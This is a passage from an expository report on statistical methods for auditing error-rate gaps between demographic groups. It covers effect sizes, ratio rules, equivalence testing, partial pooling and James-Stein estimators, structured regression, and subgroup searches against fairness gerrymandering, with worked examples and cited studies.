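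A second problem is that d can make rare but serious mistakes look unimportant. If a system wrongly accuses 0.1% of one group and 0.2% of another, d is only about 0.03, the same as for group A. Yet the second group's risk is twice as high, which means 1,000 more false accusations per million people. For d to reach 0.2, the second group's rate would have to be about 0.7%, seven times the first group's. Switching to h makes this worse, because the rate would have to be 1.7% for h to reach 0.2.

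Some errors come from dividing a gap by the standard deviation of the group averages. Group averages vary much less than individuals do, so the result is far larger. If the fifteen ordinary groups in the invented audit all had error rates of exactly 10%, the twenty rates would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, compared with 30 points among individuals. A's result would rise from 0.03 to 0.27, and C's from 0.17 to about 1.4. These numbers are not Cohen's d, and his benchmarks do not apply to them. Readers need to know which denominator an auditor used, particularly as software may offer a choice. SolasAI's *solas_disparity.residual_standardized_mean_difference*, a function that compares prediction errors between groups, lets the user set both the denominator and the threshold for a flag, according to its documentation.

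### When size and significance disagree

The simulated patient records in *KAISEN* show how far apart the two kinds of ranking can be. For each demographic attribute, the benchmark takes the two groups that differ most and records the gap in their true or false positive rates, whichever is larger. It then counts for how many of 16 diseases the gap is significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction:

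| Attribute | Groups | Average gap | Patients with the disease in the smallest group | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5 | 27.4 points | 9 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 2 | 18.5 points | 123 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 4 | 11.3 points | 30 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 2 | 9.5 points | 112 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 2 | 3.4 points | 149 | 0 of 16 |

The gap is larger for race than for food security, and slightly larger for age than for disability, but both orders reverse when the gaps are ranked by statistical significance. *KAISEN* concludes that audits reporting only effect sizes or only p-values mislead in opposite directions. Someone who saw only the p-values might conclude that the models have no age gap, although the audit had too little power to tell, while someone who saw only the effect sizes would not know that the race figure depended on about nine patients. The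 race figure is probably also too high, because picking the two most different of five groups favours chance extremes, as Lum and colleagues showed.

Across all 15 attributes, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the number of diseases with a significant gap was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when the gap was divided by the attribute's minimum detectable gap. This improvement is less informative than it seems because the minimum detectable gap is a multiple of the standard error, so dividing by it produces something close to a test statistic, which ought to predict significance. A more useful result is that for 12 of the 15 attributes, the average gap was smaller than the data could reliably detect. Because the patients were simulated, these figures test auditing methods and provide no evidence about how real clinical models perform for patients.

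### Margins in points and ratios

Auditors can avoid standard deviations altogether by setting a tolerance margin, the largest gap that they decide in advance to accept. A margin of 5 percentage points is easy to explain to the people affected, and so is a rule that no group's error rate may be more than 1.25 times the comparison rate. The two can give opposite verdicts:

| Comparison rate | Group's rate | Difference | Ratio | 5-point margin | Ratio limit of 1.25 |
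|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2.0 | accept | reject |
| 10% | 11% | 1 point | 1.1 | accept | accept |
| 40% | 48% | 8 points | 1.2 | reject | accept |

A margin in percentage points is too lenient when errors are rare, and a ratio can be too lenient when they are common. An auditor worried about both problems can require a group to meet both limits.

The best-known ratio limit is the US four-fifths rule for hiring and promotion, which federal agencies presented as a rule of thumb in guidelines adopted in 1978. They said they would generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages that group. A smaller difference could still count if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it came from small numbers and was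 not statistically significant.

The second exception matters a lot for small groups. In Wang's example, with selection rates of 30% and 40%, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule even though the gap is not significant. If the system had selected one more of the 40 people in the smaller group, the ratio would have been 0.81, which passes. A group of 25 whose true selection rate equals a known reference rate of 40% fails by chance about 15% of the time. If both rates are 10%, it fails 27% of the time.

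The result also depends on which outcome the auditors count. Suppose a system approves 98% of applicants in one group and 90% in another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.92, well above four-fifths, but the second group's rejection rate is five times the first group's. Applying the rule to accuracy instead of error rates would hide large differences in the same way.

### The 0.15 limit in essay scoring

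Companies that score school and university tests by machine have used a standardised limit for years. They have people score some of the same answers, and then calculate

standardised mean difference = (average machine score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

The calculation, repeated for each group of test-takers, compares two sets of scores for the same answers, so a real difference in writing skill between groups does not count against the machine. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual limit of 0.15 to a 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) reports that this calculation is typically the only subgroup comparison anyone carries out or publishes.

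Texas used the limit for its school reading and writing tests in spring 2024. Machines alone scored about 72% of the 9.7 million answers, and the state had people score a random sample of about 917,000 to check the machine scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024). The report gives separate results by sex and for Black, Latino, white and economically disadvantaged students and English learners. Every group was within 0.15 on all 24 questions.

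Noise was not much of a concern in Texas, because even the smallest group had over 3,600 answers to each question. It would be a concern with only 25 answers. If machine and human scores have a correlation of 0.8 and the same average, the measured difference in a sample that small will exceed 0.15 by chance about 24% of the time.

A small average difference can also hide large errors in both directions. In Texas, two models scored each essay, and the state added their scores together. On the writing-conventions part of the grade 7 essay, one model scored 0.09 standard deviations lower than the human scorers and the other scored 0.23 higher, well over the limit of 0.15. The combined score was only 0.07 higher, so it passed. The state also checked how often the machine gave exactly the same score as a person. One two-point question failed that check for boys and for students learning English,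 although it was within the 0.15 limit for both groups. Casabianca and colleagues found a clearer case in another test, where the average difference was 0.01 but the machine predicted individual scores poorly.

Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, include the standardised difference in a free tool alongside several other comparisons by group, such as how closely the machine's scores follow human ones. They treat a large difference as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, consider the standardised difference insufficient on its own for language models that score essays, because nobody can fully trace how such a model arrives at a score. They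 also note that test companies may not check small groups at all.

How much a difference matters depends on how people use the score. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) studied notable differences between machine and human essay scores for some demographic groups on an older version of the GRE, a US test for graduate school applicants. The test used the machine's score only to check the human one, so the differences didn't harm anyone's result. They could have changed people's marks if the machine had scored the essays alone.

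### Testing whether a gap is small enough

Whereas an ordinary test looks for evidence that the true gap is not zero, equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance margin, and looks for evidence that it is smaller. Auditors can carry it out with a confidence interval for the gap:

1. If the whole interval is inside the margin, the gap is small enough to accept.
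2. If the whole interval is outside the margin, the gap is too large.
3. If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, the data do not settle the matter.

The standard version at the 0.05 level uses a 90% interval, because it combines two one-sided tests. A 95% interval is slightly stricter. Here are the 95% Wilson intervals for the invented audit, with a margin of 5 points in either direction:

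| Group | Interval for the gap | Is there a gap? | Is it within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 to +1.6 points | yes | yes |
| C | +1.8 to +8.8 points | yes | unclear |
| D | +0.9 to +15.5 points | yes, if tested alone | unclear |
| B | −1.1 to +29.1 points | unclear | unclear |
| E | −10.0 to +3.3 points | unclear | unclear |

A's gap is real and falls well inside the margin. C has the same p-value as A, but its gap could be anywhere from under 2 points to nearly 9. The auditors found 60 mistakes among C's 400 members and would have needed to find at least 74 to show that its gap was larger than 5 points.

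Accepting A's gap is still a choice about values. One extra mistake per hundred people is a small increase in each member's risk, but it adds up to 100 extra mistakes among the 10,000 people tested. B's much larger gap amounts to two or three extra mistakes. Auditors who care about the total number of people harmed might want the developer to address A's gap first.

Equivalence testing also removes the advantage a developer gets from a small sample. A developer with little data is likely to get a reassuring "no significant difference" from an ordinary test, but cannot use an equivalence test to show that the system is acceptable. With a 5-point margin and a comparison rate of 10%, a group needs about 200 members to pass even if its observed error rate is exactly 10%. It needs about 390 to have an 80% chance of passing when its true error rate is 10%.

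A claim that all twenty groups are within the margin needs no correction for multiple tests. Every group has to pass, so the auditors can make the claim wrongly only if a group with too large a gap passes its own test. But if each group has an independent 80% chance of passing, all twenty will pass only about 1% of the time.

### Anterior's audit of its own system

Anterior, a US company, makes software for prior authorisation, in which a health insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The software either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. Selvaraj and colleagues, who work for the company, compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted every disagreement as an error. They set a margin of 5 points in advance:

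| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap | Power to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 points | 100% |
| Ages 22–50 and over 50 | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 points | 100% |
| Low and high socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.6 to +2.8 points | 88% |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.8 to +3.7 points | 51% |

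All four intervals are inside the margin, so all four comparisons pass a plain equivalence test. Selvaraj and colleagues still call the result for race inconclusive, because they also require at least 80% power before ruling out a meaningful gap. This condition is stricter than necessary, since an interval inside the margin is already evidence against a gap of 5 points. But the result for race was sensitive to adjustment. When they adjusted for the insurers' different medical guidelines and for one other characteristic at a time, all three intervals for race extended past 5 points, while the intervals for sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed inside the margin.

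The grouping limits what the audit can show about race. The patients' documents stated race in only 13% of cases, and the company combined everyone who was not white into one group. The group's average could hide a high error rate for one ethnicity. The error rate also combines wrongly recommended approvals with unnecessary referrals to a person, and those referrals can delay a patient's treatment. Two groups could have the same error rate while one waited longer for care.

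The 5-point margin is generous. With error rates of about 6%, a gap that size would mean that one group's rate was nearly twice another's. If the company had chosen 2 points instead, the unadjusted results for sex and age would still have passed, but the result for socioeconomic status would also have been inconclusive.

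## The case for pooling information across groups

Corrections and tolerance margins affect which gaps are declared, but they don't change the measured error rates. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object that this leaves the worst estimation errors in place. A Bonferroni correction widens the interval around each estimate but doesn't move the estimate, even if it is too high or too low by chance. Gelman and colleagues prefer a multilevel model, which estimates all the groups together and moves each group's estimate towards the others. This is partial pooling, a compromise between using only a group's own data and giving every group the same rate.

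Like Rothman, they rarely believe that a true gap is exactly zero. They worry more about getting its direction wrong or badly misjudging its size.

### How strict thresholds exaggerate gaps

In a group of 100 people, such as group D, a gap from the known rate of 10% is significant after a Bonferroni correction for twenty tests only if the system makes at least 20 mistakes. If the group's true error rate is 15%, the true gap is 5 points, but the auditors can declare a gap only if they measure at least 10 points. They do so about 11% of the time, and the gaps they declare average 11.4 points.

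Without the correction, 16 mistakes are enough for the auditors to declare the gap. They do so 43% of the time, and the gap they report averages 8.3 points. The correction prevents false alarms, but it also makes them exaggerate real gaps more.

Gelman and colleagues show what pooling does instead with a simulation modelled on eight US schools that coached pupils for a college entrance test. They drew true coaching effects for the schools, added realistic sampling error and compared all 28 pairs of schools, 1,000 times over:

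| Spread of true effects (standard deviation) | Method | Pairs declared different | Of these, right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, separate estimates produced at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations. The multilevel model did so in only 5%, even though it contained no explicit correction for multiple testing. But every pair in the simulation truly differed, so the model missed nearly all of the real differences.

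Pooling leads to less cautious conclusions when groups clearly differ. Gelman and colleagues reanalysed the average maths scores of US states, which had been officially compared using a method that controls the false discovery rate. Their multilevel model supported more confident claims than the official method because the differences between states were large compared with their standard errors.

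### How far each estimate moves

The amount of pooling depends on s, the standard error of a group's measured rate, and t, the between-group standard deviation, which is how much the groups' true rates vary around a common rate. The auditors keep a share w of the gap between the group's measured rate and the common rate and discard the rest.

- The measured gap is the true gap plus a sampling error, so the pooled estimate is wrong by w × sampling error − (1 − w) × true gap.
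- If the two parts are independent, the average squared mistake is w²s² + (1 − w)²t².
- This is smallest when ws² = (1 − w)t², which gives

w = t² ÷ (t² + s²).

A group with a small standard error keeps nearly all of its gap, and a group with a large one keeps little. Here is the invented audit with a common rate of 10% and a between-group standard deviation of 3 points:

| Group | People | Standard error | Share kept | Measured rate | Pooled rate | 95% interval after pooling |
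|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.99 | 11% | 11% | 10.4% to 11.6% |
| C | 400 | 1.5 points | 0.80 | 15% | 14% | 11.4% to 16.6% |
| D | 100 | 3 points | 0.50 | 17% | 13.5% | 9.3% to 17.7% |
| B | 25 | 6 points | 0.20 | 20% | 12% | 6.7% to 17.3% |
| E | 25 | 6 points | 0.20 | 0% | 8% | 2.7% to 13.3% |

B's rate drops from highest to third highest, behind C and D. Only the intervals for A and C exclude 10%, so the conclusions happen to match those from the three corrections.

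Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, each of these intervals contains the group's true rate with 95% probability if the model is right. We can therefore also use the model to calculate the probability that a group's gap exceeds the 5-point tolerance margin. This is about 23% for C, 24% for D, 13% for B and practically zero for A. C's gap is almost certainly real and D's is less certain, but the two are about equally likely to exceed the margin.

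### Estimating how much the groups differ

The 3 points in this example were assumed. Auditors usually estimate the between-group variance with Cochran's correction, the same subtraction that Lum and colleagues use for their summary measures. When the estimate is zero, every group gets the same pooled rate.

In the real data from the eight schools, the measured effects ran from −3 to 28 points, but the standard errors were so large that the most likely value for the between-school variance was zero. Using only that value would treat the true effects as identical across schools. Gelman and colleagues instead average over all the plausible values, which moved the estimate for the school at 28 points to 11 and the estimate for the school at −3 to 6.

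In the invented audit, the estimate depends on the sizes of the fifteen groups that came out close to 10%. If their measured rates were all exactly 10%, the calculation would give:

| Size of the other fifteen groups | How groups count | Between-group standard deviation | D's pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | equally | 3.1 points | 13.6% |
| 400 each | equally | 2.8 points | 13.3% |
| 100 each | equally | 1.7 points | 11.7% |
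| 400 each | by number of people | 0.8 points | 10.5% |

The last row falls so low because A, with 10,000 people and a gap of only 1 point, dominates the calculation. D has 17 mistakes among 100 people in every row, but its pooled gap ranges from 0.5 to 3.6 points.

Estimates of how much true error rates vary between groups are more precise when there are more groups. If auditors knew the true rates of five groups exactly, and those rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the underlying standard deviation would run from 1.8 to 8.6 points. With twenty groups, it would run from 2.3 to 4.4 points. In practice, sampling error in each group's rate adds further uncertainty.

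A Bayesian model also needs a prior, which states how much variation the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The prior can matter a lot when there are few groups. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, reanalysed a trial of a lymphoma drug that worked well overall. A hazard ratio below 1 means that the drug helps. Among low-risk patients the measured ratio was 1.17, which points towards harm, but the interval was wide, from 0.63 to 2.19. Six pooled models all estimated a benefit, with ratios between 0.68 and 0.89, but whether it was modest or substantial depended on the analyst's choice of model and prior.

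### The James-Stein estimator

Partial pooling is related to an older method for estimating several averages at once, each measured with the same amount of normally distributed noise. *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators* (2016) recounts that in 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein found an estimator whose total squared error is lower on average than that of the raw measurements whenever there are at least three averages. This holds whatever the true values are, so the groups don't have to resemble one another, although the improvement is larger when they do.

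*Ensemble minimaxity of James-Stein estimators* (2022) notes that the guarantee need not hold when the noise differs between measurements, as it does in a fairness audit whose groups differ in size. In 1975 the statistician Mary Ellen Bock devised a version of the James-Stein estimator for unequal noise, but it shrinks every group's gap by the same proportion. If the other fifteen groups in the invented audit were at 10%, this version would keep 46% of each gap. B would move from 20% to 14.6%, and A would move from 11% to 10.5% even though it has 10,000 people.

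The other weakness is that the guarantee covers only the total error, not the error for each group. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out that James-Stein estimators do much worse than the raw measurements for values far from the rest. One remedy is to limit how far any estimate can move from its raw measurement. With a limit of one standard error, group B's estimate could not fall below 14%.

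### Structured regression

A single common rate is a crude target for intersectional subgroups. The six Hispanic women over 80 in Herlihy and colleagues' sample of diabetes patients probably have more in common with other women over 80 than with the average patient. Their structured regression makes use of such relationships:

1. Measure each subgroup's rate in the usual way and estimate its standard error. Since a tiny group cannot supply a reliable standard error, average the variance for one person across all groups, then divide by the size of each group.
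2. Describe each subgroup by its features. The diabetes data had four races, four age bands and two sexes. Ten features record these attributes (the main effects), and 32 more, one for each subgroup, let it depart from what its race, age and sex would predict (the interactions). Seven further features describe the patients' health and outcomes, such as their average number of hospital stays in the previous year.
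3. Fit a linear model that predicts the rates from the features by making this sum as small as possible:

   sum of (predicted rate − measured rate)² ÷ squared standard error + λ × sum of the absolute coefficients.

4. Choose the penalty λ by checking which value best predicts data held out from the fit. When λ is zero, the model returns the measured rates unchanged. When λ is very large, every subgroup gets the same rate.

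The penalty, known as the lasso, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A subgroup therefore keeps its own interaction term only if that term improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Because the penalty deliberately biases the estimates, ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues instead use the lasso to select features, refit the model with a penalty on only the unselected ones, and repeat this on resampled data.

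Herlihy and colleagues also use goodness-of-fit tests to investigate where the differences come from. One test compares a model containing race and sex with a model that adds their combination. If the second fits significantly better, a group such as Black women has more or fewer errors than the separate effects of race and sex would predict. Another test checks whether demographic attributes still help predict errors after accounting for a factor such as poor audio quality. Identifying such a factor can suggest a repair, but they stress that it doesn't lessen the harm.

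These tests worked in most of the artificial datasets the researchers built. When age and race had separate effects, the tests detected both effects and showed no significant interaction. When only the combination of age and race mattered, they detected the interaction. But in another dataset, the test for an interaction between age and race was highly significant even though the number of diagnoses explained all the differences.

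### Results on hospital and speech data

To check the estimates against a known answer, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it. They tested a model that flagged the 20% of patients most likely to return to hospital, using six performance measures, and compared five ways of estimating each subgroup's result:

- the standard estimate, which uses only the subgroup's own data
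- Bock's version of James-Stein
- empirical Bayes, which applies the weight w with a between-group variance estimated from the data
- model-based metrics, an earlier Bayesian method that models the system's risk scores
- structured regression

James-Stein, empirical Bayes and structured regression were all much more accurate than the other two, especially for subgroups of 25 people or fewer. The three performed similarly, though structured regression tended to do best in small subgroups and empirical Bayes was marginally better in large ones. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling itself, and the extra features added little on these data.

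Structured regression gave intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, with coverage close to the intended level. Model-based metrics gave the narrowest intervals, but these missed the true value too often.

The goodness-of-fit tests detected demographic differences in the selection rate, the false positive rate and the accuracy after allowing for the patients' health. They detected none in the false negative rate (p = 0.47), but the intervals for that rate remained very wide because pooling cannot make up for so few readmitted patients.

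For speech recognition, the true error rates were unknown, so the researchers could only compare structured regression with the standard estimate. They used 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers, transcribed by five commercial systems. Both methods gave the highest word error rates for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. Structured regression moved the estimates for Black men and white women towards the middle, and moved them further when the researchers averaged each speaker's recordings first.

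That averaging also changed a conclusion. Tests that treated every recording as independent supported an effect of combining race and sex beyond their separate effects (p below 0.001). The evidence for this combined effect disappeared when the tests treated each speaker as one case, though race and sex each mattered.

### Later tests and extensions

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the work on structured regression, keeps the separate and combined effects but estimates how much each kind of effect varies. For sex and age, for example, the model has one variance for differences between the sexes, one for differences between age bands and one for effects specific to each combination. It sets these variances using a formula that estimates the method's error, so it doesn't have to hold back any data.

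On hospital records and the Adult income data, SureMap was significantly more accurate than structured regression, James-Stein and the raw rates, mainly because it did better in small groups. On recordings from the Common Voice speech dataset, it did about as well as James-Stein. The researchers left out groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data, so they could not test the methods on the rarest groups.

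The method can also use data from other organisations that use the same system. In one test, a model trained on Californian census records predicted incomes in 49 other states and Puerto Rico. Sharing each place's group averages typically halved the error compared with the raw rates, and improved the estimates in all but two places. Participants exchange only summary figures, so a hospital with six patients in some group could learn from other hospitals without seeing their records.

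*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) provides a more independent check. It estimates language models' accuracy on many topics by pulling each topic's measured accuracy towards a regression prediction. On average, this pooling gave a squared error 30% lower than the raw rates and 20% lower than the regression alone. Structured regression was about as efficient. Pooling cut the typical squared error by 19% when every group had 10 questions and by 14% when every group had 50. With 50 questions per group, the regression alone was 52% worse than the raw rates.

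Pooling is also used to evaluate what people want from language models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that uses people's choices between pairs of systems to estimate an overall rating for each system, with partially pooled adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. This separates the effects of the three characteristics, but because the adjustments are added together, the model would not reveal a preference specific to one combination of them.

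Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, borrow information in a different way, starting from an identity:

group's false positive rate = overall false positive rate × (group's share of false positives ÷ group's share of people whose right answer is no).

If a group accounts for 6% of the false positives but only 3% of the people who should have received a negative prediction, its false positive rate is twice the overall rate. The researchers estimate these shares with models fitted to all the patients, and can add outside records that contain no predictions or outcomes. In their simulations, the older method sometimes had too few cases to produce an estimate, while the new one always produced one. The new method assumes that, once the model accounts for a patient's measured characteristics, group membership does not further help predict the patient's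 outcome without treatment. The simulations suggest that moderate violations of this assumption have little effect on the estimates, but auditors cannot easily check this in a real group of ten.

### When pooling hides a badly served group

The model can't easily distinguish a small group that a system serves badly from a small group with a high error rate due to chance. Suppose group B's true error rate is 20%. Over many samples of 25 people, its pooled rate would average 12%, so the estimate would miss four fifths of the 10-point gap. The pooled interval would contain the true rate only about 5% of the time. This is how the model is designed to work, because it assumes that gaps of 10 points are very rare. If that assumption is wrong for one minority, its members are the ones harmed. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates lean towards less disparity and could make people too optimistic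 about fairness.

Wolbers and colleagues tested this case directly. They simulated 1,000 trials of a drug that helped most patients but did nothing for one subgroup, which made up 30% of the total. Each trial had 25 overlapping subgroups:

| | Separate estimates | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval contains the truth for the unhelped subgroup | 95% | 73% to 93% |
| Unhelped subgroup correctly ranked worst | 51% | 63% to 67% |
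| 95% interval contains the truth for whichever subgroup ranks worst | 81% | 89% to 93% |

The ranges cover six pooled models. In the one that pooled most strongly, the average estimate was that the drug cut the risk by about a fifth in the subgroup it did not help. Yet pooling also identified that subgroup more often, because fewer small subgroups appeared to do worse by chance. Separate estimates are more reliable for a group the auditors named beforehand, while pooled estimates are more reliable for a group they pick out because it ranked last.

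Pooling can produce larger errors when the differences between groups vary from place to place. The US government does not publish a group's state average on its national school tests if fewer than 62 students in the group sat the test. In some years, this rule has excluded the results of American Indian and Alaska Native students in over 40 states. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) used simulations to test pooling as an alternative to withholding these averages. The standard model allowed states to differ in their overall level but assumed the same racial differences in every state. In states with unusual patterns, its 95% intervals contained the true average only 50% of the time. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, the figure was 2%.

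Yavuz and Kaplan's own model estimates separately how much each effect varies between states, and pools less when it varies a lot. Its intervals contained the true value 93% of the time, and the average error for Asian students in Alaska fell from 18.6 points to 6.8. But in groups of three students or fewer, the average error was 22 points, compared with 8 for the standard model. Those groups had true averages close to the national ones by design, which favored the standard model. Even so, Yavuz and Kaplan found that their model's precision improved with sample size at about the same rate as that of the raw averages, so better intervals did not bring more precise estimates.

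### Better targets and visible raw rates

Defenders of pooling reply that the problem is a poor model. Gelman and colleagues treat groups as draws from one distribution only when nobody has a reason to expect one group's value to be higher than another's. Any such reason belongs in the model. Auditors often have one, since they may be investigating a group because its members complained.

A group-level predictor changes the rate towards which the model pulls a group's estimate. If everyone in group B is over 80, and other groups of that age have error rates of about 16%, the model can pull B's estimate towards 16% instead of 10%. With the same weight of 0.2, B's pooled rate becomes 16.8% rather than 12%. This works only if the harm follows a pattern that other groups share. If B's problem comes from something unique to its members, such as a dialect that nobody else in the test speaks, the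 predictor may pull the estimate in the wrong direction.

An interaction term lets the model represent a problem unique to one combination of attributes, but the data for that term come from the same few people, so the model shrinks it heavily too. When Khodak and colleagues added interactions between pairs of attributes to their model of income predictions, the single-place estimates became slightly worse. Most of the benefit came from the overall level and the separate effects of race, sex and age.

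Auditors can also publish both the measured and the pooled estimates. Wolbers and colleagues recommend adding pooled estimates to the charts of subgroup results that clinical trials routinely publish. For group B, readers would see a measured rate of 20% (interval 9% to 39%) and a pooled rate of 12% (interval 7% to 17%). They would know that the pooled rate depends on an assumption about how much groups differ, and could ask to see it under several assumptions.

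Fogliato and colleagues point out that their pooled intervals are guaranteed 95% coverage only on average across all groups. With twenty groups, the intervals for nineteen could almost always contain the true value while the interval for the twentieth almost never does. The researchers caution against using such intervals to test a claim about a single group.

Publishing both estimates does not show which is closer to B's true error rate. If the standard deviation between groups is 3 percentage points, a group needs 100 members for its own observed rate to get half the weight in its pooled estimate, and 400 for it to get four fifths.

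## The case for searching finer subgroups, and its dangers

Multiple-testing corrections, tolerance margins and pooled estimates all start from a list of groups, so they cannot reveal a problem in a group that is not on it. A subgroup search looks through many combinations of attributes for the largest gap in error rates. Its supporters say auditors need one because a system can have similar error rates across sexes and across ethnicities, and still have a higher error rate for a particular combination of the two.

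Suppose auditors test 400 people, 100 from each combination of sex and two ethnicities:

| | Ethnicity X | Ethnicity Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 18 mistakes in 100 | 2 in 100 | 10% |
| Men | 2 in 100 | 18 in 100 | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Separate audits by sex and by ethnicity can both find no gap even when women of ethnicity X have nine times the error rate of men of the same ethnicity. Checking every pair of attributes isn't always enough. If all eight combinations of three yes-or-no attributes are equally common, a system could fail only the people who have exactly one of the attributes or all three, and the error rate would still be the same for every combination of two attributes.

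Group A in the invented audit could contain a similar problem. Its 10,000 members have an error rate of 11%, which easily passed the 5-point margin. But 9,000 of them could have a rate of 10% and the other 1,000 a rate of 20%. Searching by the right attribute would reveal those 1,000 people, because their gap would be more than ten standard errors, enough to survive a correction for a million tests. Searching within group B, which has 25 members, would mostly find noise.

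### Fairness gerrymandering

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. In their example, a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of the people of each sex and half of the people of each race, but no Black women.

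A developer can cause this unintentionally by training a model to satisfy a fairness rule for each attribute separately. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) tested this kind of training on four real datasets and found that the resulting models still treated some subgroups very unequally.

Kearns and colleagues turn the search for such subgroups into a prediction problem. If someone can predict a system's decisions from people's demographic attributes alone, the system must be treating some group differently. For false positives, the audit goes like this:

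1. Keep only the people whose right answer is no, so that every yes is a false positive.
2. Train a model to predict, from demographic attributes alone, which of these people get a yes.
3. Treat the people for whom the model predicts yes as one candidate group, and the people for whom it predicts no as another.
4. Multiply each candidate's share of all the people tested by its gap from the overall rate. Report the group if the result exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance.

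It is easiest to see why this works when the overall rate is 50%. Predicting yes for a group with a higher rate, and no for everyone else, is then correct with probability

1/2 + 2 × group's share × group's gap.

The same formula applies to a group with a lower rate if the predictions are reversed. Black women make up a quarter of the example and have a gap of 50 points, so predicting no for them and yes for everyone else is right 75% of the time. The better the prediction, the larger the group's share multiplied by its gap. When false positives are rare, a model can be right most of the time by always predicting no, so the auditors need a version that weights different kinds of mistakes differently.

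Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can find the worst group in every case, even if the groups are simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary learning methods often succeed anyway. The researchers used linear regression to search a dataset on communities and crime for groups defined by a weighted sum of 18 attributes. But when such a search finds no unfairly treated group, the system may be fair or the search may have missed one.

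### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

A group's share multiplied by its gap is its number of extra mistakes divided by everyone tested. This way of ranking groups favours large ones:

| Group | Gap from 10% | Extra mistakes | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 point | 100 | 3.33 |
| C | +5 points | 20 | 3.33 |
| D | +7 points | 7 | 2.33 |
| B | +10 points | 2.5 | 1.67 |

Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by the group's size because nobody can estimate a tiny group's gap accurately. The weighted gap is much easier to estimate. Doubling the number of yes-or-no attributes squares the number of groups, but only about doubles the number of people needed to estimate every weighted gap to a given precision.

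Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that this leaves small minorities unprotected. A group one-tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times larger before the audit flags it. With a tolerance of 0.01, the audit can never flag a group that makes up less than 1% of the people, even if the system is wrong about every member of that group and right about everyone else.

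They also argue that size weighting discourages developers from collecting data. In their example, a system is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. If collecting more data raises the group's share to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 and the system fails, although it is no worse than before. Using the group's share of the population instead of its share of the data would remove this incentive but would still leave the smallest groups unprotected.

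Sampling noise doesn't justify weighting each gap by the group's size. The standard error shrinks with the square root of that size, so multiplying the gap by the square root is enough. A and C then score the same, whereas weighting by size gives A five times C's score. The extra weight on A makes sense only if the auditors care about the total number of mistakes.

### How fast the number of groups grows

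With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for three attributes, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Himmelreich and colleagues counted the groups that a fairness audit in Europe might have to cover. They took three yes-or-no attributes (such as being non-white), three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which gives

2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups.

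This leaves out age. Adding five age bands would bring the total to 12,960.

The list grows further if the search can merge categories. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, allow a group to contain any combination of an attribute's values, such as the youngest and oldest age bands together. An attribute with five values has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 such combinations. Four such attributes give 31⁴, or about 920,000 groups, and a fifth raises the total to about 29 million.

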